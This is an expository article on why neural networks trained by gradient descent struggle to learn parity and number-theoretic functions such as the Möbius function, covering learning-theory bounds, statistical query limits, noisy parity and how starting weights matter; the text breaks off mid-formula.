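# What arithmetic tasks reveal about the functions neural networks can learn

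## What it means for a neural network to be able to learn a function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each unit, or "neuron", takes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, and training is a search for a setting that gives the desired function. The search fails if no such setting exists, but it can also fail to find one that does.

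The second kind of failure occurs with some very simple arithmetic. A small network can compute exactly whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, yet standard training on examples often does no better than chance. Functions like this have been a known difficulty for neural networks since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed what the perceptron, an early and very simple network, could not do.

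### The functions

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. The string 1011 has three 1s, so its parity is 1. For two bits, parity is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Full parity counts all the bits. A hidden parity counts only the bits in some subset that the learner does not know, and a sparse parity is a hidden parity whose subset has only a few members. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ subsets, so there are 2ⁿ possible parities.

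Some student projects and popular demonstrations use "parity" to mean whether an integer is odd or even. That is a different and much easier task than computing bit parity, because the last binary digit gives the answer. For example, the integer 3 is odd, but its binary form, 11, has even bit parity.

The other functions come from number theory and depend on how an integer n factors into primes. Primality is whether n is prime. An integer is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is not squarefree; otherwise, it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The Liouville function λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number.

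| n | Prime factors | Prime? | Squarefree? | μ(n) | λ(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 · 3 | no | yes | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | 7 | yes | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | 3 · 3 | no | no | 0 | +1 |
| 12 | 2 · 2 · 3 | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| 30 | 2 · 3 · 5 | no | yes | −1 | −1 |

The Möbius function μ(n) and the Liouville function λ(n) are equal when n is squarefree. Both then resemble a parity function, but they depend on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors, which can't be read directly from its digits.

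### Training on labelled examples

A labelled example is an input together with the correct output, such as the pair (1011, 1). Training begins with random weights. The network computes its outputs on some examples, and a loss function, often the average squared difference between output and label, measures how wrong they are. Calculus then gives the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

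new weights = old weights − (step size) × (gradient of the loss)

Full gradient descent averages the gradient over all the data at each step. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method in practice, uses only one example or a small batch.

Whether a network has learned a function depends on its error on new inputs, not just its loss on the training examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a predictor that stores every training example and returns the stored label for those inputs and 0 for all others. Its training error is zero, but if half of all inputs have the label 1, it is wrong on about half of the new ones.

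### Three ways to fail

A hypothesis class is a set of candidate functions. For a network with fixed wiring and a fixed activation function, the class usually contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. These are the representable functions. The reachable functions are a smaller set, more relevant for most purposes, for which training finds suitable weights with feasible resources. This set depends on the wiring, the training method, the starting weights and the resources available. Learning theory accordingly splits a trained network's error into approximation, estimation and optimization error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) expresses this as three requirements: the class must contain a good predictor, the algorithm must find it, and it must still work on unseen data.

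Training cannot teach a network a function that no setting of its weights and biases computes. For example, a single neuron that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, and 0 otherwise, cannot compute XOR. To output 1 when exactly one input bit is 1, it would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. To output 0 when the bits are equal, it would need b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the first pair of inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no choice of w₁, w₂ and b satisfies all four.

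*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) reports a set of arithmetic tasks in which whether a network can represent a task almost entirely determines whether it learns it. The networks' activation function raises its input to the power k. They can represent a task of the form ma + nb, where a and b are the inputs, only if m + n = k, and they can represent none of the nonlinear tasks in the set. The theory predicted that 510 of the 585 training runs would fail, and all 510 did. Of the remaining 75, 74 succeeded, and the other succeeded with longer training.

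**There are too few examples.** Suppose the class is finite, with |H| functions, one of which is correct. Call a function bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A given bad function agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad function at all survives is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm). To push this below δ it is enough to have

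m ≥ ln(|H| / δ) / ε

examples. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, which makes the requirement surprisingly mild. For hidden parities over 100 bits, |H| is 2¹⁰⁰, and with ε and δ both at 1% the formula asks for about 7,400 examples, out of some 10³⁰ possible inputs. The bound assumes a learner that can somehow pick out a function in the class that fits all the data. How long the picking takes is another matter. For networks too, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the network, that is, no faster than some fixed power of it.

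When a large network fails to learn a function, the interesting obstacle is usually that training does not find the weights, because large networks can represent a wide range of functions. A network with one hidden layer can compute any function of n bits by using one hidden neuron for each input on which the answer is 1. This may take up to 2ⁿ neurons, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that any single architecture that covers every such function must grow exponentially with n. Functions that a computer can evaluate quickly need far smaller networks. If a program computes the answer in T steps, a network of size proportional to T² can compute it too. Roughly, each layer holds the contents of the computer's memory at one moment, and the connections to the next layer carry out one step of the program. Each network handles inputs of one fixed length, so 100-bit and 200-bit strings need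 different networks.

A network that computes parity can be constructed by hand, without the general theorem. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes one that takes the XOR of the first two relevant bits, then the XOR of that result with the third, and so on. Each XOR takes a few neurons, so the network stays small.

The guarantee is weaker for μ and λ. Primality has fast exact tests, so compact networks for it exist. But *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) notes that no known algorithm for computing μ(n) is significantly better than factoring n, and there is no publicly known fast way to factor large integers on an ordinary computer. *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that talk of one in late November 2026 was still rumour. So nobody currently knows of a network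 of reasonable size that computes μ for very large n.

Representability can also be an empty notion if it is defined too loosely. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines a function as expressible within a class if some member of the class agrees with it on every input, whether or not anyone could find that member from data. By this definition, the class of all functions can express every function, including those that no computer can compute. Learning can look trivial too, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *On the universality of deep learning*, because anyone who knows the target function can set the weights to compute it before training starts. They pose two questions that avoid this problem. The first is whether training from a random start, chosen without regard to the target, can learn a given function. The second is whether training from some well-chosen start can learn an unknown function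 from a known family.

Training is not guaranteed to succeed. Finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Gradient descent is a heuristic that works very well on photographs and text, but Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, calls its failures the main source of error with neural networks. The standard example of such a failure is parity, which Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, describe as a target that networks can express perfectly but cannot efficiently learn by gradient descent. They argue that any account of why deep learning works has to be compatible with this.

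None of this determines what an AI system can compute by other means. A language model given a list of parity examples in its prompt could reason about them or write a program, without any change to its weights. The Alignment Forum essay likewise argues that the impossibility results for parity concern learning from the labels alone and do not limit the mathematics a language model can do.

### Correlation, and what counts as learning anything

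If we write each bit as a sign, with +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, the parity of several bits is their product. The correlation of two functions is the average, over all inputs, of the product of their values. If both functions take only the values +1 and −1, a correlation of 1 means they agree on every input, −1 means they disagree on every input, and 0 means they agree on exactly half of the inputs.

Two bits are enough to show how parity behaves under this measure:

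| First bit | Second bit | XOR | XOR × first bit | XOR × second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| | | **Average** | **0** | **0** |

Both averages are zero, so someone who sees only one of the two bits can't guess their XOR better than chance, although the two bits together determine it completely. The majority vote of three bits, by contrast, agrees with each bit on six of the eight inputs, a correlation of 1/2, so a learner that looks at a single bit is already right 75% of the time and can improve from there. Gradient descent gets almost no signal from hidden parities because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve the guess.

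Any claim that a network has learned something needs a baseline, and the natural one is the accuracy of the best constant guess, which gives the same answer for every input. This baseline is 50% for parity and very nearly 50% for λ, but it can be quite different for other functions. A random integer is squarefree with probability 6/π², so always answering "squarefree" is right 60.79% of the time, and always answering 0 for μ(n) is right 39.2% of the time. Near 10¹³, only about one integer in thirty is prime, so a network that calls every number composite scores roughly 97% without having learned anything about primes.

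Weak learning means beating the best constant guess by a small but non-negligible margin. Authors differ on how small the margin may be. For balanced yes-or-no labels, Abbe and Sandon require accuracy to exceed one half by a fixed amount, however long the inputs become. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, measure squared error and require a non-negligible improvement over a network that always outputs 0. Pozdnyakov lets the margin shrink as the number of digits d grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/d. The standard is deliberately low, because a training method that fails to meet it cannot learn the function well either.

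A network can beat the constant guess by several points without computing the function, because it can exploit some crude regularity of the integers and contain nothing that resembles factoring. Lowry-Duda found that conversations with other mathematicians kept turning to algorithms for computing μ(n), although the networks were only trained to predict it, and that this obscured what the networks were doing.

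### Why use arithmetic

Real-world data make it hard to tell why a network failed. People mislabel photographs, the supply is finite, and nobody can write down the function that a perfect classifier would compute. With arithmetic, the labels are exact and a program can produce as many labeled examples as an experiment needs. Lowry-Duda drew two million integers from the range up to 10¹³, which computers can factor easily, and could have drawn billions more without repeats. Number theory also provides the baselines, so even a gain of one percentage point is meaningful.

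The larger benefit is that failures are easier to diagnose. For parity, a researcher can write down weights that work and calculate how many examples suffice, so if a big enough network with enough data still fails, the fault lies with training. Failures on μ are harder to diagnose. Lowry-Duda calls small trained networks "one-sided oracles" because success shows that the input carries usable information about the answer, while failure could come from too little data, too small a network, or an encoding (the way of writing n as input) that makes the answer hard to extract.

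## Why gradient descent gets almost no signal from a hidden parity

In the hidden parity problem, the secret subset is drawn at random from all 2ᵈ subsets of d bit positions, so it usually contains about half of them. The learner sees random d-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of its bits in that subset. Gradient descent does very badly at this problem, although Gaussian elimination solves it easily.

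### Elimination modulo 2

Write the secret subset as a string of d bits, with vᵢ = 1 if position i belongs to it and vᵢ = 0 otherwise. The label of an input x is then

label = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d (modulo 2)

where "modulo 2" means that only the remainder after division by 2 counts, so 1 + 1 = 0. The learner knows x and the label, so every example is a linear equation in the unknown v's. Suppose d = 3 and the secret subset consists of positions 1 and 3. Three examples might be:

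| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | v₁ + v₂ = 1 |
| 011 | 1 | v₂ + v₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0 |

Any integer added to itself is 0 modulo 2, so adding the equations for 110 and 111 cancels v₁ and v₂ and leaves v₃ = 1. The equation for 011 then gives v₂ = 0, and the equation for 110 gives v₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, done modulo 2.

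Three examples are not always enough for three bits. With 101 in place of 111, the new equation would be the sum of the other two, and the subset containing only position 2 would fit the data as well as the true one. A few extra examples make this unlikely. A wrong subset gives the right label on exactly half of all strings (the proof is below), so it fits m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ᵈ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them fits is below 2^(d−m). With ten more examples than bits, that chance is under one in a thousand. For 100 bits, that means 110 examples, far fewer than the roughly 7,400 given by the general formula for finite classes, which has to allow for wrong functions that err on only 1% of inputs. The work of solving the equations grows roughly as d³, or about a million elementary steps for 100 bits.

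### Why being nearly right does not help

When each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity over a subset S is the product of the bits in S. Multiplying it by the parity over a different subset T cancels every bit the two subsets share, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. This leaves the product of the bits that lie in exactly one of the subsets. There is at least one such bit because S and T differ, and flipping it reverses the sign of the product. The inputs therefore form pairs in which the product is +1 for one member and −1 for the other, so its average over all inputs is zero. Any two distinct parities are therefore uncorrelated, and even a candidate subset consisting of 49 of the 50 relevant positions predicts the label no better than a coin flip.

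### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient itself. Let H be the set of possible targets and |H| their number. For a target h and weights w, let F_h(w) be the average loss over all inputs, and ∇F_h(w) its gradient, which determines the next training step. The quantity they bound is the variance of this gradient across targets:

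Var = average over h in H of ‖∇F_h(w) − M(w)‖²

Here M(w) is the mean of the gradients for all the targets in H, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the variance were zero, the training step would be the same whichever subset was secret. Their theorem is that, for mutually uncorrelated targets,

Var ≤ G(w)² / |H|

The remaining symbol, G(w), measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. If p_w(x) is the output on input x, then G(w)² is an upper bound on the average, over inputs, of the squared length of ∂p_w(x)/∂w. G(w) does not depend on the target.

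For the squared loss the proof is short. The gradient of ½(p_w(x) − h(x))² is (p_w(x) − h(x)) · ∂p_w(x)/∂w, and the target appears only in the term −h(x) · ∂p_w(x)/∂w. Averaged over inputs, that term is, for each weight, minus the correlation between the target h and the derivative ∂p_w(x)/∂w, which is the same function for every target. Uncorrelated targets behave like perpendicular axes, so by the reasoning behind Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of this function with all the targets add up to at most its average square over inputs. Dividing by the number of targets, |H|, bounds the average squared correlation per target, and summing over the weights gives the bound G(w)²/|H|. The theorem also covers common classification losses, including the hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and grows linearly otherwise.

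For d = 30, |H| is 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, so the signal, meaning the part of the gradient that depends on the target, typically has a length of at most G/√|H| = G/32,768. Training normally estimates the gradient from a batch of m examples, with a sampling error of around G/√m. Reducing that error to the size of the signal would take a batch of about 2³⁰ examples, as many as there are distinct inputs. For d = 100, the signal is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ of G, and single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, would round it away even if the averages were exact. A wider or deeper network does not help, because its size and shape affect the bound only through G, which scales the error as well as the signal.

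The theorem covers one setting of the weights, but training passes through many. To extend it to training, suppose that every gradient has a small error. For all but a tiny fraction of targets, the true gradient is so close to the mean M(w) that the error can hide the difference, and the next weights can then be the same for all of those targets. Each step separates only a tiny fraction of the targets from the rest, so training needs exponentially many steps. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the argument works even if the error is much smaller than a computer's rounding error. The argument applies to a randomly chosen target, and by itself does not establish whether one fixed parity is hard.

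The 2017 experiment is consistent with this. It used the hinge loss to train a network with one hidden layer of 10d neurons. That is more than enough, since 3d/2 hidden neurons can represent any parity of d bits. At d = 30, the network had 300 hidden neurons when 45 would have been sufficient. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it did not rise above chance in any reasonable time. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem from about 40 examples. The threshold of 30 depends on the network and the computing power used in 2017, but the number of possible parities, |H|, doubles with each extra bit. If the computation needed for training grows in proportion, a thousand times more computation would add only about ten bits.

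A network can also fit its training examples and still learn nothing about the parity. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on 1,000 images. Each image was a 13 × 13 grid of squares, randomly black or white, and its label was the parity of the number of black squares. In up to 80 passes through the data, the network fit the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed only about 180 images to find the parity, even without the information that every square counted.

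The same difficulty arises with inputs other than strings of bits. Parity is a periodic function of a sum, because it alternates as the number of 1s rises. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem of Shamir's that gives a similarly tiny variance for other periodic functions of a weighted sum with unknown weights, when the inputs follow a smooth distribution such as a bell curve.

### Learners that receive only averages

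Long before deep learning, computer scientists knew that parity was hard for statistical query learners, a class of methods that Michael Kearns defined to study learning from noisy data. Such a learner submits a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of the average of q over the data. It never sees individual examples. Anyone with access to examples can produce such a reply by averaging q over roughly 1/τ² of them. Each component of a full gradient is also an average over the data, so gradient descent with full but slightly inexact gradients is a statistical query method.

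Zhao uses a counting argument to show why these learners fail on parities. The average of a query of the form y · q₀(x), with y written as a sign, is the correlation between q₀ and the hidden parity. The squared correlations between q₀ and all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or above. If the hidden parity is not among them, the reply may be 0, and the learner has ruled out at most 1/τ² subsets. Because y has only two values, any other query splits into one of this form and a part that doesn't depend on y and so gives no information about the subset. The learner therefore needs about 2ᵈτ² queries.

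With a tolerance of one in a thousand, each query rules out at most a million subsets, so 100 bits require about 10²⁴ queries. The same calculation for 30 bits gives only about a thousand, so the theorem excludes little for short strings and becomes strong only as d grows. Unlike many hardness results in computer science, it does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Elimination is not subject to this limit because it uses the exact equation that each example provides, which is lost when examples are averaged.

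Most families of targets are not perfectly uncorrelated, as parities are. For the general case, Abbe and Sandon defined the cross-predictability of a family. Draw two functions F and F′ independently from it, square their correlation, and average the result over many such draws:

CP = average over F, F′ of (average over inputs x of F(x)F′(x))²

Two random parities on d bits coincide with probability 2⁻ᵈ and otherwise have zero correlation, so their cross-predictability (CP) is 2⁻ᵈ. If the family contains just one function with values ±1, CP is 1. There are 4,060 parities over exactly three of 30 bits, so their CP is 1/4,060, and training can learn sparse parities like these. Abbe and Sandon prove that when CP shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/d, gradient descent with a little random noise in its steps cannot even weakly learn a target drawn from the family.

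They believe that labels for photographs behave quite differently. In their example, the objects in a picture correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel's colour, and it can improve from there.

Cross-predictability (CP) predicts failure better than success, because a high CP does not guarantee that a network can learn the family. A family of one function has CP = 1 even if no network of reasonable size can compute that function. Abbe and Sandon describe another family in which the target is occasionally a constant and otherwise completely random. The constants keep CP fairly high, but a learner fails on almost every draw.

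### Must every gradient-based learner fail?

Dmitry Vaintrob's essay *The subset parity learning problem* (2025) explains the result with a story. A billion dollars is buried somewhere on a large desert island, and a hermit offers you a box with a button. Each press produces the word "warmer" or "colder", which is true with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise chosen at random. The box is not worth a dollar, because detecting a bias of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 2²⁰⁰ presses.

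The gradient of a hidden parity is a detector of this sort. Its signal shrinks as 1/√|H|, so a box this unreliable corresponds to a parity over 200 bits. For 100 bits, the box would give a true reading with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and 2¹⁰⁰ presses would be enough, which is still far too many to carry out.

Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including hidden parities. Vaintrob's statement of the theorem is therefore too broad. He states that a network of reasonable size, trained for a reasonable number of steps, has an exponentially small chance of exceeding 51% accuracy, whatever its starting weights and batch size, and he concludes that no new architecture can solve the problem.

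Their network is very different from an ordinary one. They choose its wiring and starting weights in advance, without knowing the secret subset, so that one part works as a memory and another as a circuit. When an example arrives, the circuit computes what the memory should hold next, and the gradient step changes only the weights that store it, so training carries out an algorithm such as elimination. After enough examples, the network predicts new labels with an accuracy that approaches 100% as d grows. For parity, about d² connections in a number of layers proportional to log d are enough. A 2016 result by Ran Raz implies that far fewer than d²/log d connections would be too few, because the weights have to store the information from the examples.

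The construction also works without infinitely precise arithmetic, even if every weight shifts by up to 1/(d²t) at each step in a run of t examples. Errors of this size would be enough to make a statistical query learner fail.

None of this conflicts with the G²/|H| bound, which is about the gradient averaged over all inputs. The gradient for a single example depends directly on that example's label, and the information disappears only when the contributions of many examples cancel. A lower limit on the error, also due to Abbe and Sandon, makes the role of the batch explicit:

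error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) · (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

Here m is the number of fresh examples in each batch, and σ is the size of the random noise in each weight update. J, the junk flow, is the typical gradient size summed over training when the labels are coin flips. With m = 1 the last factor is at least 1, so the formula normally guarantees nothing. With very large batches that factor is close to CP^(1/4), which is exponentially small for hidden parities. The error must then stay near one half unless σ is also exponentially small.

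Training must therefore be restricted in some way for gradient descent to fail. It is enough to average gradients over very large batches with slight imprecision. The 2018 paper proves that training on single examples also fails if the updates are noisy enough or if each example can change only a limited part of the network. Vaintrob's outline of the proof assumes a learner that has some noise and uses only information averaged over examples, and his conclusion is correct for such learners.

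Everyday training falls in between, using batches of moderate size. Zhao cautions that the statistical query bounds do not automatically apply to it, because its updates still contain information from individual examples. But ordinary networks lack a starting point designed to exploit that information. They start with random weights, which are themselves an obstacle, and both experiments and theorems provide evidence that they fail on large hidden parities.

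### When some of the labels are wrong

Abbe and Sandon point out that exponentially small noise in the gradient makes full gradient descent fail, while the same amount of noise in the labels would not harm Gaussian elimination. Elimination also fails once a substantial fraction of the labels are wrong.

Elimination adds equations together, so errors in the labels accumulate. If each label is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the sum of t equations is right with probability 1/2 + (2ε)ᵗ/2. If 90% of labels are right, 2ε = 0.8. With 100 bits, elimination typically adds about 50 equations to find one unknown, and 0.8⁵⁰ is about one in 70,000, so the answer is right barely more than half the time.

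The standard remedy is an algorithm that Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003. It looks for sums of only about √d equations that isolate one unknown. To find them, it divides the positions into blocks and sorts the examples by their bits in the last block. It then adds pairs of examples that match in that block, which turns the block to zeros, and moves on to the next one. Each round doubles the number of original equations in a sum, so a few large blocks are better than many small ones. With 100 bits, ten equations per sum leave a correlation of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and a majority vote over many separate sums gives the right bit.

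A block of about 30 bits has about 2³⁰ possible values, so the method needs on the order of a billion examples before enough of them match. In general, both the number of examples and the running time are 2^(O(d/log d)), which is only slightly better than trying all 2ᵈ subsets. Vadim Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that d^(1+γ) examples are enough, for any small constant γ, but the running time rises to 2^(O(d/log log d)).

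Both results still stood in September 2026. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, describe them as the state of the art after more than 20 years. Their own algorithms use similar resources for a related task: certifying, when the labels are random, that no subset's parity matches much more than half of them. Cryptographers have built encryption and message authentication schemes on the assumption that noisy parity is hard. A network's failure on noisy parities is not evidence of a weakness peculiar to gradient descent, because no known algorithm solves them efficiently.

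Elimination still works when errors are rare. If fewer than about one label in d is wrong, a set of d equations has a fair chance of containing no errors. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) reviews what is possible at somewhat higher noise rates when each equation involves only k of the unknowns, and slightly improves the best known trade-off. For k = 5 and a noise rate of d^(−0.8), the improvement reduces the number of equations needed from about d^1.8 to about d^1.6. These methods depend on sparse equations and rare errors, so they do not carry over to parities of random strings with a constant fraction of wrong labels.

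## Why one fixed parity can also be hard, and how the starting weights matter

If the full parity is the only possible target, |H| is 1 and the G²/|H| bound rules out nothing. A statistical query learner then needs no queries, because it can just output the full parity.

Ordinary networks often fail to learn even one fixed parity. One failed in Abbe and Sandon's 2018 experiment with black and white squares. Nachum and Yehudayoff found the same problem in networks with one hidden layer and random starting weights (*On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks*, 2019). A large network fit its training examples but got about half of new inputs wrong, and a small one could not fit the training examples. They called this folklore and left the reason as an open question.

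A proof that one fixed function is hard to learn must therefore assume something about the training method, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. The useful question is whether ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights must fail to learn it.

### One target and its copies

Abbe and Boix-Adserà use symmetry to answer this for many functions. Suppose a network is fully connected, so that every input feeds every first-layer neuron, and all its first-layer weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If we swap bits 1 and 2 in every training input, keep the labels, and also swap the starting weights attached to those bits, the network computes the same outputs and receives the same gradients as before. It therefore learns the same function with the roles of bits 1 and 2 swapped. The swapped starting weights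 are exactly as likely as the original ones, so training is as likely to produce the swapped function from the swapped data as the original function from the original data.

Training with this property is equivariant under reorderings of the bits. In general, let Train(D) be the function that training produces from data D, which is random because the starting weights are. Let g be a relabelling of the inputs and g(D) the relabelled data. Training is equivariant under g if

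Train(D) and Train(g(D)) ∘ g have the same distribution

where "∘ g" means that g acts on the input first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that training learns a target f with some probability.
2. By equivariance, the same training procedure learns each relabelled copy f(g(x)) with the same probability.
3. It can therefore learn a copy drawn at random, without any information about which one it is.
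4. If there are very many copies and they are nearly uncorrelated, gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients cannot do this.
5. So it cannot learn f either.

The relevant measure of how much the copies differ is the alignment of f:

A(f) = max over h of [average over g of (average over x of f(g(x)) · h(x))²]

Here h is any function whose average square is 1. A small alignment means that no single function correlates with many of the copies at once. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that after T steps, the probability of beating the squared error of a network that always outputs 0 by at least ε is at most

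ηR√(T·A(f)) / (2τ) + A(f)/ε

where η is the step size, R is a cap on the length of the network's gradient, and τ is the size of the noise in each step. The theorem requires that the relabellings leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, as reorderings of random bits do.

A parity over k of d bits has C(d,k) copies under reordering, one for each choice of k positions. They are mutually uncorrelated, so the alignment is 1/C(d,k). For 50 bits:

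| Bits in the parity | Copies |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 |
| 25 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 47 | 19,600 |
| 49 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 |

A single fixed parity over 25 of the 50 bits is therefore as hard for this kind of training as an unknown one. The argument does not show that the full parity is hard, because reordering the bits does not change their product and so produces no other parities.

Other symmetries do not fill the gap. If the distribution of the starting weights is symmetric about zero, training is also equivariant under flipping the signs of chosen bits, but this either leaves a parity unchanged or negates it, and the negative is no harder to learn. Gaussian starting weights make training equivariant under rotations too, but a rotation generally moves strings of ±1s to points that have other coordinates, so it changes the distribution of inputs.

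Sign flips do matter for some other functions of all the bits, such as the sum modulo 8 of d bits, each written as ±1. Flipping an unknown set of bits produces a very large family of different functions, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that learning them from noisy labels would solve the noisy parity problem. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, stochastic gradient descent cannot accurately learn the sum modulo 8 from noisy labels in polynomial time, even when it trains on one example at a time with no noise added to the gradients. Pozdnyakov applies the symmetry argument to another fixed target, the Möbius function.

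For fully connected networks with symmetric starting weights, the theorem leads to a complete description of the targets that noisy gradient descent can weakly learn. These are the targets that have a non-negligible correlation with a parity over a bounded number of bits, or over all but a bounded number. With suitable starting weights, two layers are enough to weakly learn any of them, so extra depth does not enlarge the set. The set includes the parity of all the bits, which surprised Abbe and Boix-Adserà because experiments with Gaussian starting weights had consistently failed to learn it. They left the Gaussian case open.

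### Starting weights that make the full parity easy

Nachum and Yehudayoff had already found starting weights that let a network learn the full parity. The full parity is a symmetric function, meaning it depends only on how many bits are 1. In their network, the weights into each hidden neuron begin either all at +1 or all at −1, and the biases differ, so each neuron measures how far the number of 1s lies above or below some threshold. For any symmetric function, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs then has the right sign on every input. Training only has to find the weights of that sum, and a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

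These starting weights work for every symmetric function, not just parity. There are 2^(d+1) symmetric functions with values ±1, but at most d + 1 of them can be mutually uncorrelated, so the obstacle that makes hidden parities hard to learn is absent. The weights do build in the fact that the order of the bits doesn't matter.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that less preparation is enough. They make each first-layer weight +1 or −1 by an independent fair coin flip. To see why this helps, compare the weights w of one neuron with an input x, both of which are strings of d signs. The sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is the number of positions where they agree minus the number where they disagree. The two numbers add up to d, so there are (d − w·x)/2 disagreements. Each disagreement contributes a factor of −1 to the product of all the wⱼxⱼ, which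 gives

parity(w) · parity(x) = (−1)^((d − w·x)/2)

The number of disagreements is even if w and x have the same parity, and odd if they do not. For example, the weights (+1, −1, +1, +1) have parity −1, and the possible inputs sort themselves as follows:

| w·x | Disagreements | Parity of x |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| −2 | 3 | +1 |
| −4 | 4 | −1 |

A neuron's output depends on the input only through w·x. With ±1 weights, w·x determines the parity of the input, up to a sign that depends on the weights.

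Gradient descent can exploit this in a single step. Suppose that the output weights start at 0, that training changes only those weights, and that the loss is the correlation loss, which is minus the product of label and output. The first step then gives each neuron the output weight

(step size) × parity(w) × Δ

where Δ is the average of (−1)^((d − w·x)/2) times the neuron's output. For a given bias, Δ is the same for every neuron. With the common ReLU activation, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, and a suitable bias, the size of Δ shrinks only as 1/√d. At 50 bits it is about 0.057, whereas the signal for a hidden parity over 50 bits is around 2⁻²⁵ of G.

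After this step, each neuron's contribution to the output leans slightly towards the correct sign. With enough neurons, the errors average out and the network is right on all 2ᵈ inputs. Abbe and colleagues prove that about d⁴ ReLU neurons are enough, or d² if the activation levels off at 5. Stochastic gradient descent with any batch size learns the parity in a polynomial number of steps. The same starting weights also work for parities that omit a fixed number of bits, but the network has to be larger.

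This advantage depends on the starting weights being close to ±1. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each weight, the proof for the full parity still holds when σ is at most a small constant divided by d. Noise that small changes w·x by less than the gap between neighbouring values, so the sorting still works. Training fails when σ is a large enough constant, and it is not known what happens between these two noise levels.

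Abbe and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on the hinge loss. With 50 bits, the networks still learned something at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but with 100 to 200 bits they did not. Networks also failed when their starting weights were drawn from {−2, −1, 1, 2}, or were ±1 with a fifth or more set to 0. The zeros matter because a neuron with a zero weight does not depend on that bit, so its output has no correlation with the full parity. With a fifth of the weights at 0, only about one neuron in 70,000 would have 50 nonzero weights. For parities over 3 or 5 of the 50 bits, the starting weights made no visible difference, because the difficulty there is finding the relevant bits.

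### Why Gaussian weights fail

With Gaussian weights, flipping bit j changes w·x by 2wⱼ, a different amount for each bit. Inputs of odd and even parity no longer fall on separate values of w·x, and almost any interval contains nearly equal numbers of both. A ReLU neuron bends at only one point, so its output is nearly uncorrelated with the parity.

Abbe and colleagues turn this into a measure of hardness for a single target, the gradient alignment:

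GAL(f) = average over starting weights θ of ‖Γ_f(θ) − Γ_r(θ)‖²

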